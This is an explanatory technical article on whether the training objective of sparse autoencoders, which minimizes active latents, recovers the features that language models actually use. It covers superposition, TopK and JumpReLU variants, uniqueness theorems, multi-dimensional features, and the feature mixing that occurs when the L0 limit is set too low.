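# Whether minimizing active latents recovers the features a neural network uses

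## How sparse autoencoders look for a network's features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal signals of a larger one, usually a language model, to split those signals into parts that a person can examine one at a time. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. They spread quickly through the field after 2023, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of them in language processing alone. Training rewards an SAE for copying the larger network's signals closely while using few parts at a time, which does not guarantee that these are the parts the larger network uses.

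### Features, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a list of numbers for that token, called the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) examines a one-layer model whose activation had 512 numbers, one for each neuron in the layer under study.

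A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to a single concept.

Most work on SAEs therefore looks beyond single neurons for features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents and may use, such as the text being in Arabic script. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), the sum at the token "Canada" might include directions for "country", "North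 America", "starts with C" and "noun".

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. But the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which causes some interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this, called superposition, in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In their simplest case, a network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, it stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions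 in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its neighbours, a tolerable error if the neighbours are rarely present at the same time. Because five directions cannot all line up with two neurons, each neuron responds to several features.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions.

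Some researchers now doubt that superposition was ever the main reason neurons seemed hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret late layers of InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence, to architectural problems and weak tools. He reports that with ordinary later improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026), finds that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely. If they are right, SAEs are less necessary than most of the field has supposed. What an SAE's training objective finds is a separate question either way.

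### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE turns an activation x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each entry of z is one latent, each column of the matrix D is that latent's direction, and the columns form the dictionary. The language model itself stays fixed during training. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512-number activations, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used up to 16 million latents on GPT-4 in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*.

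With more latents than numbers in x, many different lists z can rebuild the same activation. Something has to choose among them, and in an SAE that is sparsity. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty that grows as the code becomes less sparse, and λ controls the trade-off between error and sparsity. The sparsity measure researchers care about is L0, the average number of latents active per input.

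A two-dimensional case shows the choice at work. Take the activation x = (3, 4), set the offsets to zero, and let the dictionary hold three latents with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Here are four of the possible codes:

| Code z | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Active latents | Sum of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
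| (0, 4, 0) | (0, 4) | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 | 3 | 12 |

Two of them are exact, and a penalty on active latents favors the one that uses only d₃. Suppose d₁ means "sidewalk" and d₂ means "tree". In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk from the window every day and coins the word "sidewalktree", which d₃ resembles. This activation alone doesn't show whether the model stored two things or one. Other activations may help, because someone who has only "sidewalktree" needs a clumsy second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree standing on its own.

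Finding the sparsest exact code is very hard in general, and an SAE's encoder only approximates it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues chose such a simple encoder partly because a stronger search might recover features that the model itself cannot read from its activations.

### Setting the number of active latents

The obvious choice for S(z) is the number of active latents, but gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. Gradient descent adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and a slight adjustment almost never changes the count, so there is no slope to follow. Early SAEs instead used the L1 norm, which for non-negative latents is the sum of their values (the last column above). The L1 norm does have a slope, and minimizing it pushes weak latents to zero.

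The L1 penalty also pushes down the latents that should stay on. In the example, a code that uses only d₃ at strength z costs (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent comes out at 4.5 where 5 would be exact, and the rebuilt activation is (2.7, 3.6). This shrinkage doesn't reduce the number of active latents. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explained in *Jumping Ahead* that halving every latent's value and doubling the length of every dictionary direction also halves the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. People training sparse autoencoders usually closed this loophole by holding the directions at length one.

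TopK SAEs dropped the penalty. The encoder keeps the k largest latents for each input, sets the rest to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone, so L0 is k by construction. Suppose the encoder in the example measures how far x points along each direction, which gives (3, 4, 5). A plain ReLU keeps all three, which gives the worst row of the table. TopK with k = 1 keeps the 5 and rebuilds x exactly. With k = 2, it keeps the 4 and the 5 and rebuilds (3, 8), an error of 16. This error remains until training improves the encoder.

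TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however much information the token carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to the whole batch instead of to each input. Their method keeps the n × k largest latent values across a batch of n activations. Inputs still use k latents on average, but in their tests some used only one and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide selection, so an input's code no longer depends on the other inputs in the batch.

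Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass unchanged, so deciding whether a latent fires no longer distorts how strongly it fires. They penalized L0 directly. To get around the missing slope, they used the *average* loss over many inputs, which changes smoothly as a threshold moves, and estimated its slope from the inputs whose values fall in a narrow window around the threshold. λ influences L0 but doesn't set it exactly, so a trainer who wants a particular L0 may have to try several values of λ. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, four layers of each model come with a wider range of dictionary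 sizes and L0 values, so users can choose the L0.

### Reading a sparsity–reconstruction plot

To compare SAEs, researchers usually plot each trained SAE as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and reconstruction error on the vertical. Varying k or λ for one type of SAE produces a curve that normally slopes down to the right, because more active latents allow a more accurate reconstruction. Researchers consider an SAE better if its point is lower and further left.

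In the example, a dictionary of d₁ and d₂ has an error of 9 with one active latent and 0 with two. A dictionary of the same size made of d₂ and d₃ reaches 0 with one, so it ranks higher on the plot for this activation. Real plots average over many activations, and they often divide the error by the error of always guessing the mean activation. Gao and colleagues used such a plot to show that TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents reconstruct better than ReLU ones at equal L0. In another version, the vertical axis instead shows how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstructed activation replaces the original.

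Gao and colleagues noted in a footnote that the ranking fails for an infinitely large dictionary, which could have a latent for every possible activation. It would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent while revealing no structure. Comparing dictionaries of the same size rules out this case, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that a wrong dictionary can still rank above the right one on the plot.

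### Why researchers build toy models

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check a dictionary against, so researchers test SAEs on toy models, where they choose the features themselves. The experimenter picks a set of feature directions, decides at random which features are present in each sample and how strongly, and adds them up. The SAE is trained only on these sums. The experimenter can then compare each latent's direction with the true ones, and the SAE's L0 with the true L0, which is the average number of features present in a sample. In one small toy model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use five features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40% of samples, so the true L0 is 2.

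Language has far more than five features. The same two researchers later built a much larger test. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) puts 16,384 features into 768 dimensions, with 34 present on average. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, just as "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. None of the SAE types the researchers tried achieved a perfect score.

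Failure on such a test is more informative than success. The data are constructed as sums of sparse directions, which is the structure SAEs were designed for, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. Even a method that passes may fail on real activations if they have some other structure.

### What the right objective would have to find

In a toy model, the right features are the ones the experimenter put in. For a trained network, "right" could mean at least three things, and features that are right in one sense may not be right in another. Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly distinguish between recovering a specified structure, giving descriptions that hold up on new examples, and identifying computations the model uses. They note that the usual loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and they treat recovery as a separate matter.

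One target is the set of factors behind the data. Given the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", Peng and colleagues would expect a good representation to show that the text is about tennis, that it names each of the two players, and that the match was a final, took place in England and was won decisively. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few such features from a very large set, and ask when a sparse dictionary must find them. Under suitable conditions, the solution is unique.

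A different target is the set of units the model computes with. These can differ from the features found in its activations, because a network can carry structure that it never uses. For example, a network might take in two numbers and treat them as unrelated, while in all its training data the two happen to lie on a complicated curve. The curve will show up in the activations, and a method that looks only at activations may well report it, although no computation in the network depends on it. *Features of the activations* are the features that best account for the statistical pattern of the activations at a layer. One way to make this precise is to choose the decomposition that describes the activations in the fewest bits. *Features of the model* are the ones in terms of which the network's computation is organised. This can be made precise with a graph that has a node for each feature and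 an edge wherever one feature helps to compute another. The features of the model are then given by the decomposition that makes the graph of the whole network simplest.

The standard loss has no term for how the activation affects the rest of the network. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their latents could in theory reflect the training data alone, and used the latents' downstream effects as an independent check. When they switched off a latent that fired mostly on Arabic script, the model's predictions of Arabic tokens got worse. This links the latent to the model's behaviour, but a successful edit does not prove that the model normally uses the mechanism the edit acted on. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed the answer through a pathway that had been inactive until the edit.

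The remaining target is an account people can read. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. A network's own units need not meet this definition. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, the protein-folding network, which might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist yet understands. A readable account also need not consist of a few active latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in ordinary prose and another to rebuild the activation from the description.

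The objective can therefore be right or wrong in more than one way. In the example above, minimizing L0 at zero error selects "sidewalktree". That is a mistake about the data if trees also appear without sidewalks, and a mistake about the model if later layers use "tree" and "sidewalk" separately. A reader might still find it an acceptable explanation. The question for real networks is when, if ever, the dictionary with the lowest L0 at a given reconstruction error identifies the factors behind the data, identifies the units of the model's computation, or gives an account that people can understand.

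## When the sparsest description is the correct one

The case for minimizing active latents rests on mathematics older than SAEs. In 2003 David Donoho and Michael Elad gave a simple condition under which a sparse code is the unique sparsest one for its input. They assumed a known dictionary, so only the code had to be found. An SAE must also learn its dictionary, and guarantees for that harder problem need more assumptions about the activations.

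### Why a sparse enough code has no rival

The condition depends on the dictionary's coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its directions. Coherence is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and 1 if two of them coincide or point in opposite ways. Any exact code with fewer than

(1 + 1/μ)/2

active entries is the unique sparsest one.

Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, prove that a code with few enough active entries is sparser than any other code that rebuilds the same activation. Subtracting one of two such codes from the other leaves a weighted combination of directions that adds up to zero. This combination uses at most as many directions as the two codes have active entries in total. If the smallest set of directions that can cancel in this way has p members,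 the two codes must have at least p active entries between them. A code with fewer than p/2 active entries is therefore the sparsest, because every other code has more than p/2.

The coherence μ puts a lower limit on p. Suppose a combination of p unit-length directions with nonzero coefficients sums to zero, and let c be the coefficient with the largest absolute value. The other p − 1 terms must cancel c along its own direction, where each can contribute at most μ|c|. So (p − 1)μ must be at least 1, which means p is at least 1 + 1/μ. The bound is half of this limit, (1 + 1/μ)/2.

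The three directions in the earlier example, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), have a coherence of 0.8, so the bound is 1.125. The code (0, 0, 5) for the activation (3, 4) has one active entry, which is below the bound, so it is the unique sparsest exact code. This doesn't show that d₃, the "sidewalktree" direction, belongs in the dictionary.

Finding the sparsest code is very hard in general, but Bruckstein and colleagues show that two fast methods always find it below the same bound. One greedily adds whichever direction most reduces the remaining error at each step. The other minimizes the L1 norm instead of the number of active entries. This is a good argument for the L1 penalty in early SAEs, but a limited one, because the theorems concern a full search for each activation, which an SAE's encoder doesn't carry out.

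### The guarantee at the size of a language model

Take activations of 2,304 numbers and a dictionary of 32,768 latents. That many directions cannot all be close to perpendicular. For m directions in n dimensions, the Welch bound gives the lowest possible coherence:

μ ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

The largest cosine similarity between any two latents, μ, is at best 0.0201 here, so (1 + 1/μ)/2 is about 25.4 and the guarantee covers codes with up to 25 active latents. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/48, but the largest similarity among the dictionary's roughly 537 million pairs would be about six times that, so the guarantee would cover fewer active latents. A single pair of even more similar latents would lower the limit further.

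| Dictionary | Coherence | Active latents covered |
|---|---|---|
| Directions spread as evenly as the Welch bound allows | 0.020 | 25 |
| Random directions | about 0.125 | 4 |
| Any dictionary with one pair at a cosine of 0.5 | at least 0.5 | at most 1 |

Coherence is a crude measure because the most closely aligned pair of directions determines it for the whole dictionary. The number p from the proof allows many more active latents. With random directions, any 2,304 are almost certain to be linearly independent, so p is 2,305 and every code with up to 1,152 active latents is the unique sparsest. But computing p for a learned dictionary requires searching through subsets of its directions, which is infeasible at this size. An SAE also tolerates some error, so sets of directions that almost cancel can undermine uniqueness too.

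The coherence bound is a worst-case result, and the worst case does occur. Tropp's *The Sparsity Gap* gives the example of a dictionary of single spikes and sine waves. In 2,304 dimensions, a signal of 48 evenly spaced spikes is also an exact sum of 48 sine waves, so neither code is sparser. Such coincidences are rare, however, when the active directions are chosen at random from the dictionary and their strengths come from a continuous distribution. If the dictionary is also spread evenly enough, the original code is almost always the unique sparsest one, up to a number of active entries proportional to n/log m. For the dictionary discussed earlier, n/log m is about 222, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant of proportionality.

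Tropp proves that, under the same conditions, a rival code that shares no latents with the original needs more than 1 + 2n/m times as many active latents, which is 14% more here. That difference is meaningful for exact codes but small for an SAE that trades error against sparsity. The result also depends on the active latents being a random combination, and features in text don't combine at random. For example, when "Canada" is active, "North America" is too.

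### When nobody knows the dictionary

A single activation can't identify an unknown dictionary, because some dictionary always contains that activation as one of its directions. Many activations together can, provided the features appear in enough different combinations. Garfinkle and Hillar (2019), in *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, give general conditions under which the dictionary with the sparsest codes is unique and changes little when the data are noisy. Some of their guarantees hold even if the researcher overestimates the size of the dictionary, which is reassuring for SAEs, since nobody knows how many features a language model has. Without further assumptions, however, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

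In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made toy activations from more features than dimensions, trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on them, and recovered the feature directions they had used. Since 2025 several groups have tried to prove when this should work.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that features appear independently and studies a simple SAE that uses the same weights for encoding and decoding and trains on reconstruction error alone. If no two feature directions have positive cosine similarity, the true dictionary becomes optimal as each feature's probability of appearing goes to zero, and it is the only optimum when the SAE has one latent per feature. In that limit, almost no activation contains more than one feature, so the SAE almost never has to separate features.

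Away from the limit, the right dictionary can still give the wrong code. In one example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the model stores the last two in opposite directions. These two largely cancel, so the SAE outputs the sparser but incorrect code 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. A better encoder could not fix this from the activation alone, because strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0.

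*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) allows several features per activation, up to a fixed maximum. Its other conditions are that strengths are never negative, that a feature is reasonably strong on average when present, that directions are nearly perpendicular, and that features rarely occur together. "Rarely" means that among the activations that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below 1/√n, where n is now the number of features. Under these conditions the true features are essentially unique, meaning that any other dictionary that meets the same conditions either matches them or splits some of them into finer pieces.

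The limit on co-occurrence matters in experiments as well as in the proof. In a test with 256 features in 48 dimensions, with three present per sample, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. They also prove that a simplified version of their training method recovers every feature when the true directions are random. That method adjusts each latent's offset until the latent fires at a chosen rate, rather than minimizing the number of active latents, so the proof supports sparse codes in general more than it supports the usual objective.

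### Why training may still miss the right dictionary

Even when the best answer is unique, training may not find it. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) analyse a loss that approximates the usual one when features mostly appear one at a time. They find solutions with zero reconstruction error whose latents match none of the true features. Counting active latents would distinguish these solutions from the correct one. A single latent that reconstructs a lone feature exactly must point in that feature's direction, so the false solutions have to use several latents for one feature, and the sparsest exact dictionary is the correct one, at least in this setting.

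Training can also stop short of zero error. Tang and colleagues give an example with two perpendicular features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two latents. The first latent responds equally to both features and reconstructs each as (½, ½), while the second never fires. The total error over the two features is 1. A perfect solution exists, but no small change to the encoder alone or to the decoder alone reduces the error, and the unused latent receives no training signal to make it fire. This helps explain why Bricken and colleagues had to restart dead latents during training.

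The encoder is another obstacle. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that a dictionary can be stable across training runs while the codes are not, because some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders that activate different latents. They also give conditions under which two runs must nearly agree on both the dictionary and the codes: reconstruction error is low on almost every input, the latents active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular as a group, and the data contains varied combinations of latents. Under these conditions, the disagreement between runs goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

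To test this, Nelson and colleagues generated activations in 768 dimensions from 4,096 random directions, with 40 active at a time. The worst-case guarantee covers at most 15 active directions at this size. They trained SAEs whose latents could take negative values, as the true codes did. With an ordinary encoder, two runs learned similar dictionaries, with an average cosine similarity of 0.935 between matched latents. But for a typical input, the latents active in both runs made up only 49% of those active in either. A greedy search with the same dictionaries raised this overlap to 91%, so the encoder caused much of the mismatch. When they let the encoder refine its code over several steps and added a penalty that kept latents nearly perpendicular if they were active together, the overlap reached 99.7% and the error almost disappeared.

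On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same encoder had the opposite effect. It reduced the reconstruction error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap fell from 53% to 38% and the dictionaries became less alike. Nelson and colleagues blame the optimization. Another possible reason is that real activations, unlike the synthetic ones, are not sums of a few fixed directions. Even perfect agreement would show only that the method is consistent, since two runs can agree on the wrong features. SAEs can also fail on suitable synthetic data. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports such a failure and treats it as a measure of the gap between what is recoverable in principle and what SAEs recover.

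### Whether real activations fit the assumptions

The recovery theorems share four premises: the activations come from a fixed set of directions, the features add linearly, few are present at once, and they depend only weakly on one another. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that recent results for SAEs, like the older ones they resemble, rest on specific assumptions about the data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) observes that an SAE can reconstruct activations whose features violate these assumptions. Low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that the assumptions hold.

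The premise that few features are present is perhaps the easiest of the four to accept. Nobody can measure the true L0 of a language model without knowing its features, but the average-case theory doesn't require extreme sparsity, and the synthetic test with 40 active directions in 768 dimensions supports this. If the true L0 is in the tens, the sparsity requirement alone need not prevent recovery.

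Ordinary language often violates the weak-dependence condition. For 32,768 features, Chen and colleagues limit co-occurrence to 1/√32,768, or about 0.55%, and related features such as "Canada" and "North America" exceed that. Recovery may still be possible, since the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary for every method. But it is no longer guaranteed for features that are related in meaning, and there an SAE can become sparser by mixing correlated features.

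### Features with more than one dimension

Researchers who assume that features add linearly usually also assume that each feature has one direction and one strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for exceptions. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. Otherwise they count it as a single multi-dimensional feature.

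In "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear", Engels et al. searched for multi-dimensional features by grouping SAE latents with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found that the days of the week and the months of the year each lie in order around a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic, and their interventions on the activations support the view that the circle is the unit of computation in these tasks.

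Optimizing for sparsity makes it harder to find a circle as a single feature. Suppose the seven days of the week are points spaced evenly around a circle. Two coordinates describe every point, but most points need both. A dictionary with a separate latent for each day reconstructs every point exactly with one active latent, so it has a lower L0. On the circle, moving forward two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees. In the sparsest dictionary, it becomes seven unrelated facts, such as Monday leading to Wednesday. Each latent is easy to interpret and describes the input correctly, but the dictionary hides the circular structure that makes the arithmetic simple.

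One reply is that this requires only a modest change to the theory. Engels and colleagues regard the circles as linear because each lies in a small flat subspace, and they restate the superposition hypothesis using small subspaces instead of single directions. They also found the circles with SAEs, so groups of latents carry the information even if no single latent does. Another reply is that the interpretation of the circles may be wrong. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses correlated one-dimensional features, though the question remains contested.

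Features like the days of the week may be common. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) report in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* that multi-dimensional shapes are highly prevalent in language models. Each latent in a bilinear autoencoder responds to a quadratic function of the activation, so one latent can pick out a curved region that an SAE would use many latents to cover. Autoencoders with different built-in assumptions about shape found the same subspaces but different dictionaries within them. For such features, the subspace may be well defined even where the individual directions are not.

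### Circuits that read the same space differently

A fixed dictionary can fail even if every feature has one dimension and its own direction. Suppose a language model stores a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, and each animal is a particular combination of fifty directions for attributes such as size and furriness. Some of the model's circuits (the parts that carry out a particular computation) look up facts about elephants and read the "elephant" direction. Others compute whether someone with allergies should stay away and read the "furriness" direction, whatever the animal is.

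Both sets of features are real parts of the computation, but no dictionary can give both sets their correct values. The activation for an elephant equals the elephant direction at full strength, and it also equals the sum of fifty attributes at their own strengths, so adding the two descriptions gives twice the activation. In the example with d₁, d₂ and d₃, three circuits that read those directions from the activation (3, 4) would get the values 3, 4 and 5. But using these values as a code reconstructs (6, 8), the worst result in the earlier table. Halving every value fixes the reconstruction but gives each circuit's input the wrong strength.

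Minimizing L0 selects a dictionary of animals, because one active animal latent replaces fifty active attribute latents. Facts about elephants then look simple, but a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand inputs, one per animal. A dictionary of attributes makes the size circuit simple but makes every fact about elephants depend on fifty inputs. In this model, the sparsest dictionary describes some circuits correctly and others very poorly.

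Critics of the example argue that an elephant which is only a bundle of attributes isn't a fundamental feature. A model with a proper concept of an elephant should be able to represent a tiny, pink, furry one and still tell it from a rabbit with the same attributes. That requires a separate "elephant" direction, and then a dictionary of attributes and labels works. Defenders reply that calling the attributes fundamental doesn't make the elephant circuits easier to follow, because those circuits still respond to one combination of attributes. This seems right for explaining the computation, but someone who only wants the factors behind the data can reasonably prefer the attributes, even though minimizing L0 would not select them. The example is constructed, and how often trained networks work this way is an open question.

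Many early hopes for SAEs rested on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that everything a network computes can be expressed through features that each have their own direction and meaning. A large enough dictionary of these features would then describe the whole model. The readable directions found so far support only the weaker claim that networks represent *some* things this way. A network might keep a counter for an internal loop, which has a clear role in the computation but matches no property of the text. A chess program might always move its knights legally by using many small heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule. Supporters of SAEs can give up the strong hypothesis and still expect to find many useful features, but then even a perfect dictionary might not fully describe the network.

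## What goes wrong when too few or too many latents may fire

Even if a language model's activations meet every assumption of the recovery theorems, a researcher still has to decide how many latents may fire. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, ICML 2026) showed that this choice affects which directions the SAE learns, as well as the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy shown in the usual plots. If L0 is below the true L0, training can move away from the correct dictionary even when it starts there.

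### Five features and a limit of 1.8

Their first test uses the small toy model described earlier, with five perpendicular features and a true L0 of 2. One feature, f₀, tends to appear with each of the other four, and there are no other correlations. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then lowered L0 to 1.8. L0 can be fractional because BatchTopK limits the total number of active latents in a batch, not the number for each input. They started this SAE from the correct dictionary, so a bad starting point couldn't explain the results. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of f₀, but no component of one another. When f₀ was instead negatively correlated with the other features, their latents gained a negative component of f₀. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them.

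The mixing grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features. Slightly overlapping feature directions, as in superposition, made the results noisier but did not change the pattern.

Negative shares are especially worrying in language, where most pairs of concepts have little to do with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" latent that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Adding this latent's direction to an activation to steer the model toward French poetry also pushes the model toward the opposite of Harry Potter, which may be meaningless to it. They suspect that this is one reason steering with SAEs often disappoints, but they didn't test it.

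### Fifty features and a true L0 of 11

The second toy model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations. The most common feature is present in 34.5% of samples and the rarest in 5%, and the true L0 is 11. SAEs with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for common features were the worst affected. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features but still learned many correctly.

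To find the cause, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE from the true directions and limited it to an average of five active latents per sample. Over 100,000 samples its error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong dictionary had an error of 2.73, which is 44% lower. The SAE with the correct dictionary has to leave out six features in an average sample and reconstructs no part of them. In a mixed dictionary, a latent that fires for one feature also adds a little of the features that tend to occur with it, so it recovers part of what the limit excludes.

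### Why mixing lowers the error

An example with two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, shows the effect. Suppose that f₁ appears alone in 40% of samples, both appear in another 40%, and neither appears in the rest. Both have strength 1 when present. The SAE has two latents, uses the same directions to encode and decode, and can activate only one latent at a time, although the true L0 is 1.2.

| Directions of the two latents | Error when f₁ is alone | Error when both are present | Average error |
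|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ and f₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂ (scaled to length one) and f₂ | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| f₁ and f₁ + f₂ (scaled to length one) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct dictionary, in the first row, loses f₂ entirely whenever both features are present. The mixed latent in the second row rebuilds f₁ alone as (0.69, 0.46) and the pair as (1.15, 0.77). Both reconstructions are inexact but not far off, and the average error falls by more than half. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use these two rows in their proof and keep the second latent fixed at f₂. If the second latent can change too, the error drops to zero. The last row shows this with a dictionary that has a separate latent for the combination, like "sidewalktree" in the earlier example.

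According to Theorem F.1, if two perpendicular features sometimes appear together, the dictionary that gives an SAE of this kind the lowest expected error mixes them. The proof compares only particular dictionaries. It shows that an equal mixture has lower expected error than the correct latent if the two features appear together more than half as often as f₁ appears alone.

Theorem F.2 covers rarer pairs and any number of features, for a TopK SAE that encodes and decodes with the same directions and has no offsets. If, with nonzero probability, latent i fires while feature j is present but j's latent is not among the top k, then the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so some arbitrarily small change to the dictionary lowers that error.

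The proof adds a small amount ε of feature j to latent i. When both features are present at strength 1 and only latent i fires, this lowers the error from 1 to (1 − ε)²/(1 + ε²), a reduction of roughly 2ε. When feature i is present without j, it raises the error by only about ε². With ε = 0.1, the reduction is 0.198 and the increase is 0.0099, so the change lowers the total error unless feature i appears alone at least 20 times as often as the pair. Even then, a small enough ε still lowers it. This is why the five-feature SAE mixed features even though it started from the correct dictionary.

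The theorem doesn't explain all the experimental results. Strengths are positive, so the calculation always favors a positive share. But the trained SAEs took on negative shares of negatively correlated features and no share of uncorrelated ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the same argument covers the negative case, but it doesn't cover that case without offsets.

The decoder's offset can account for both results. It can supply the average amount of a feature that the latents leave out. If that feature is less common than usual when latent i fires, the offset adds too much of it, and a negative share of the feature in latent i corrects the excess. If the feature is unrelated to whether latent i fires, latent i needs no such correction.

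The theorem also applies beyond cases where the SAE's L0 is below the true L0. It holds if *any* input contains more than K features, even when the average is exactly K. If five independent features are each present 40% of the time, the average is two, but 32% of inputs contain more than two. Training would therefore push a TopK SAE with K = 2 to mix features, even though that seems to be the right setting. BatchTopK can use four latents on an input with four features and fewer on other inputs, which probably helped the toy experiments succeed at the true L0.

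### What this means for the sparsity–reconstruction plot

The same comparison undermines the plot that researchers use to rank SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for the 50-feature model, with one curve for trained SAEs and one for the correct dictionary at different limits. The trained SAEs had lower error at every L0 below 11. Even at an L0 of 1, where their latents bore little relation to any feature, they ranked above the correct dictionary. A training method that always found the true features would therefore rank lower on this plot, and its inventor might well abandon it.

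Comparing SAEs with the same L0 and number of latents doesn't help, since these SAEs already matched on both. The ranking would be more reliable at or above the true L0, where the correct dictionary can reconstruct everything, but nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

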